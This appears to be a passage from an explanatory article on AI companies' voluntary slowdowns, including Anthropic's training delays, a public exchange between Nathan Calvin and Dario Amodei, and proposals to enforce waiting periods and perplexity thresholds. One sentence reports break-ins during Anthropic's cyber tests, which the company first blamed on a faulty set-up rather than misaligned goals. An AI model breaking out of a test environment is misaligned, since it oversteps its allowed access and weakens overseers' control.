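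Anthropic's promised 14-day wait is harder to verify. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company says it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. It may still use the model immediately for alignment, security and other safety work. InstructGPT showed that these two kinds of research can be very hard to tell apart, and Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic has not said whether anyone will check which research jobs use the new model.

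The 14-day wait probably slows capability research only slightly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 48 days apart. If it finished training a new frontier model that often, its capability researchers would have to use the previous one for 14 days out of every 48, or 29 per cent of the time. They could keep working during those days and would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one. The wait gives staff time to notice problems with a new model before it influences the next, which may matter more than the small loss of speed.

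### What six weeks is worth

Neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI has published an estimate of what the six-week delay costs, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so six weeks of progress is worth

15 × 6/52 ≈ 1.7 points

In September the two leading models were about 2 points apart. The leading company would lose most of its advantage if it made no progress for six weeks while the other advanced at the usual rate. If the company behind made no progress instead, the gap would nearly double. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

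The calculation probably overstates the damage to Anthropic. While pretraining is postponed, the company can keep improving its existing models, its researchers may find better methods for the run, and the computers it had set aside can do other work. But the delay is "at least" six weeks, and moving more than 100 people to safety could slow other projects long after January. Individual scores on the index are also uncertain by several points, which is more than the whole estimated effect. The scores measure general ability, so they don't show how much danger the delay avoids.

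By the same calculation, OpenAI's two-week pause in August equals about 0.6 points. Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from general release between February and June, which would equal about 5 points, but this delayed sales more than research because Anthropic and its partners were using the models throughout.

### Costly choices and abandoned promises

An unusual public exchange in October 2026 addressed whether such sacrifices make up for broken promises. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, was unimpressed by Anthropic's defence of its leaked draft bill and listed nine decisions that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei answered him at length on 21 October, as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*.

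Four of Calvin's items concerned growth. Anthropic had started a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spent heavily on speeding up AI research, and let Claude take the lead in 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. Two concerned weaker rules: the revised scaling policy, and the separate compliance framework, which has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. The rest were the draft bill, the remark about second place, and a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed the break-ins during its cyber tests on a faulty set-up rather than misaligned goals, a claim it later withdrew.

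Amodei replied with his own list of choices that had lost Anthropic money or influence and, in his view, made AI safer. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that they also block legitimate biologists, and competitors use this to win customers. He said Anthropic was the only frontier company that refused to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, even those operating from other countries. It had supported California's SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular, and export controls that some of its business partners opposed. He also mentioned the dispute with the Pentagon and the delay of Mythos, which he thought had lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

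According to Mowshowitz, who published the reply with a summary, Amodei called the four items about growth ordinary business and said they predated his call for a slower pace. Amodei defended the weaker rules as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the draft bill better.

Some of the choices on Amodei's list also served Anthropic's interests. For example, limits on chip exports hold back Chinese competitors, and a reputation for safety attracts staff. Amodei acknowledges that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each choice. Mowshowitz thinks that the sacrifices were real but that Anthropic had other strong reasons for several of them. The list is still good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, because a company that cared only about money would hardly have clashed with the Pentagon or annoyed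 the biologists among its customers.

But the list doesn't fully answer Calvin. A costly choice shows what a company's leaders wanted at the time, whereas a promise is supposed to bind the company even if its leaders change their minds or are replaced. Anthropic was free to make most of the decisions Amodei names either way. The biological safeguards are the clearest exception, because the scaling policy required stronger protections once a model became dangerous enough, and Anthropic put them in place. The list may reassure people who trust Amodei's judgement, but anyone who wants protection from his mistakes will care more about the rules Anthropic gave up.

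### Why some restraint lasted

The few cases come from only two companies, but their differences may explain why some promises held. The table leaves out Anthropic's private assurances because people disagree about what they were.

| Restraint | Largest cost to the company | Could outsiders see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | Its place in the race | Only if another project was clearly ahead | Never used; missing from the 2026 principles |
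| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | No limit | Partly, from its safety reports | Made conditional |
| Anthropic's biological safeguards | Some customers | Yes, users notice the refusals | Kept |
| Anthropic's refusal of two military uses | Government business, perhaps more | Yes, the Pentagon would know | Kept |
| OpenAI's August pause in reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Hardly | Completed, by its own account |
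| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | Six weeks or more | Hardly, apart from the prospectus | Not over |

With both failed promises, nobody could say in advance how much the company might lose. A company that stops until its safeguards are adequate, or until a rival has finished building AGI, might never catch up. But managers can plan for losing some customers or pausing for two weeks. The size of the loss alone doesn't explain which promises held. The dispute with the Pentagon could have ruined Anthropic, while its pledge to pause is not known to have delayed training by a day.

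Promises seem more likely to last when people can see whether they are kept. Biologists would quickly notice if Anthropic relaxed its filters, and so would competitors who advertise that theirs are looser. Employees probably matter too, because they can see things the public can't and can leave for a rival. But visibility wasn't enough to save the pledge to pause, which Anthropic changed openly despite bad publicity.

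Rivals have matched only the less demanding commitments. Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, and Altman made the same promise that day, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not stopped training at the same time. When OpenAI paused in August and September, the others carried on. When Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November, OpenAI published a proposal for industry-wide limits that day. The proposal had no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body, according to Tech Trenches.

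OpenAI's position has also shifted. In September Altman said that companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, and that competitive pressure could never justify recklessness. He also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risks are acceptable, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* describes this as his most detailed statement on pacing up to then. By the end of November, however, OpenAI was arguing for common standards partly because it had lost ground to competitors by pausing alone in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It wanted rules that would let a company be careful without falling behind.

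### Making a slower pace enforceable

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Axios that the companies have only themselves to blame for the race. He argues that it might never have become so intense if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. The leading developers now say they want binding rules, though they differ on how detailed the rules should be.

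Amodei's November proposal is more specific. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and a government agency or licensed testers would check the results. Under his speed limit, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Regulators could also set capability thresholds and block any model that passed one without matching safeguards. Such a rule addresses the reason the pledge to pause failed, because a company that stopped at a threshold would know that its American rivals had to stop there too.

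To enforce it, regulators need a measure of capability that developers can't easily manipulate. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the text has N tokens, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI has published its own models' improvements in perplexity and has asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents such shared standards as a starting point for keeping people in control as AI becomes more capable.

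Perplexity is a practical measure because it changes smoothly as models improve, it takes little compute to calculate, and developers can measure it during pretraining, before the model can act as an agent. But comparisons are fair only if developers use the same text, make sure no model has trained on it, and correct for differences in tokenization. Perplexity also captures little of what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's August pause concerned reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore not cover some of the progress that alarmed OpenAI.

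A waiting period is simpler to define, but inspectors would have to know when a model finished training and which research jobs used it afterwards. Developers could keep secure records of both and give evaluators access to them. A company might still train several models in parallel so that one was always past its waiting period, and regulators would need to decide whether to allow that.

Critics also worry about who could afford to comply. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market can easily pay for government tests, embedded evaluators and a wait of up to three months, while a smaller developer trying to catch up would face the same costs with far less money. Amodei would apply the rules only to developers at or near the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups but not one that comes close enough to compete with Anthropic.

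Foreign competitors are a harder problem. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used for his model, has proposed an international effort to control when the most capable systems arrive. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group considers starting with American regulation because that might come first. Other researchers want the United States and China to lead an agreement that would cap the size of training runs. Because the two governments don't trust each other, the caps would be verified by tracking chips.

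Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months. If American research stopped entirely during a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead. The actual loss would be much smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models, but it would recur with each new generation. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The controls are meant to preserve the lead that a slower pace would reduce, though they may also make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate.
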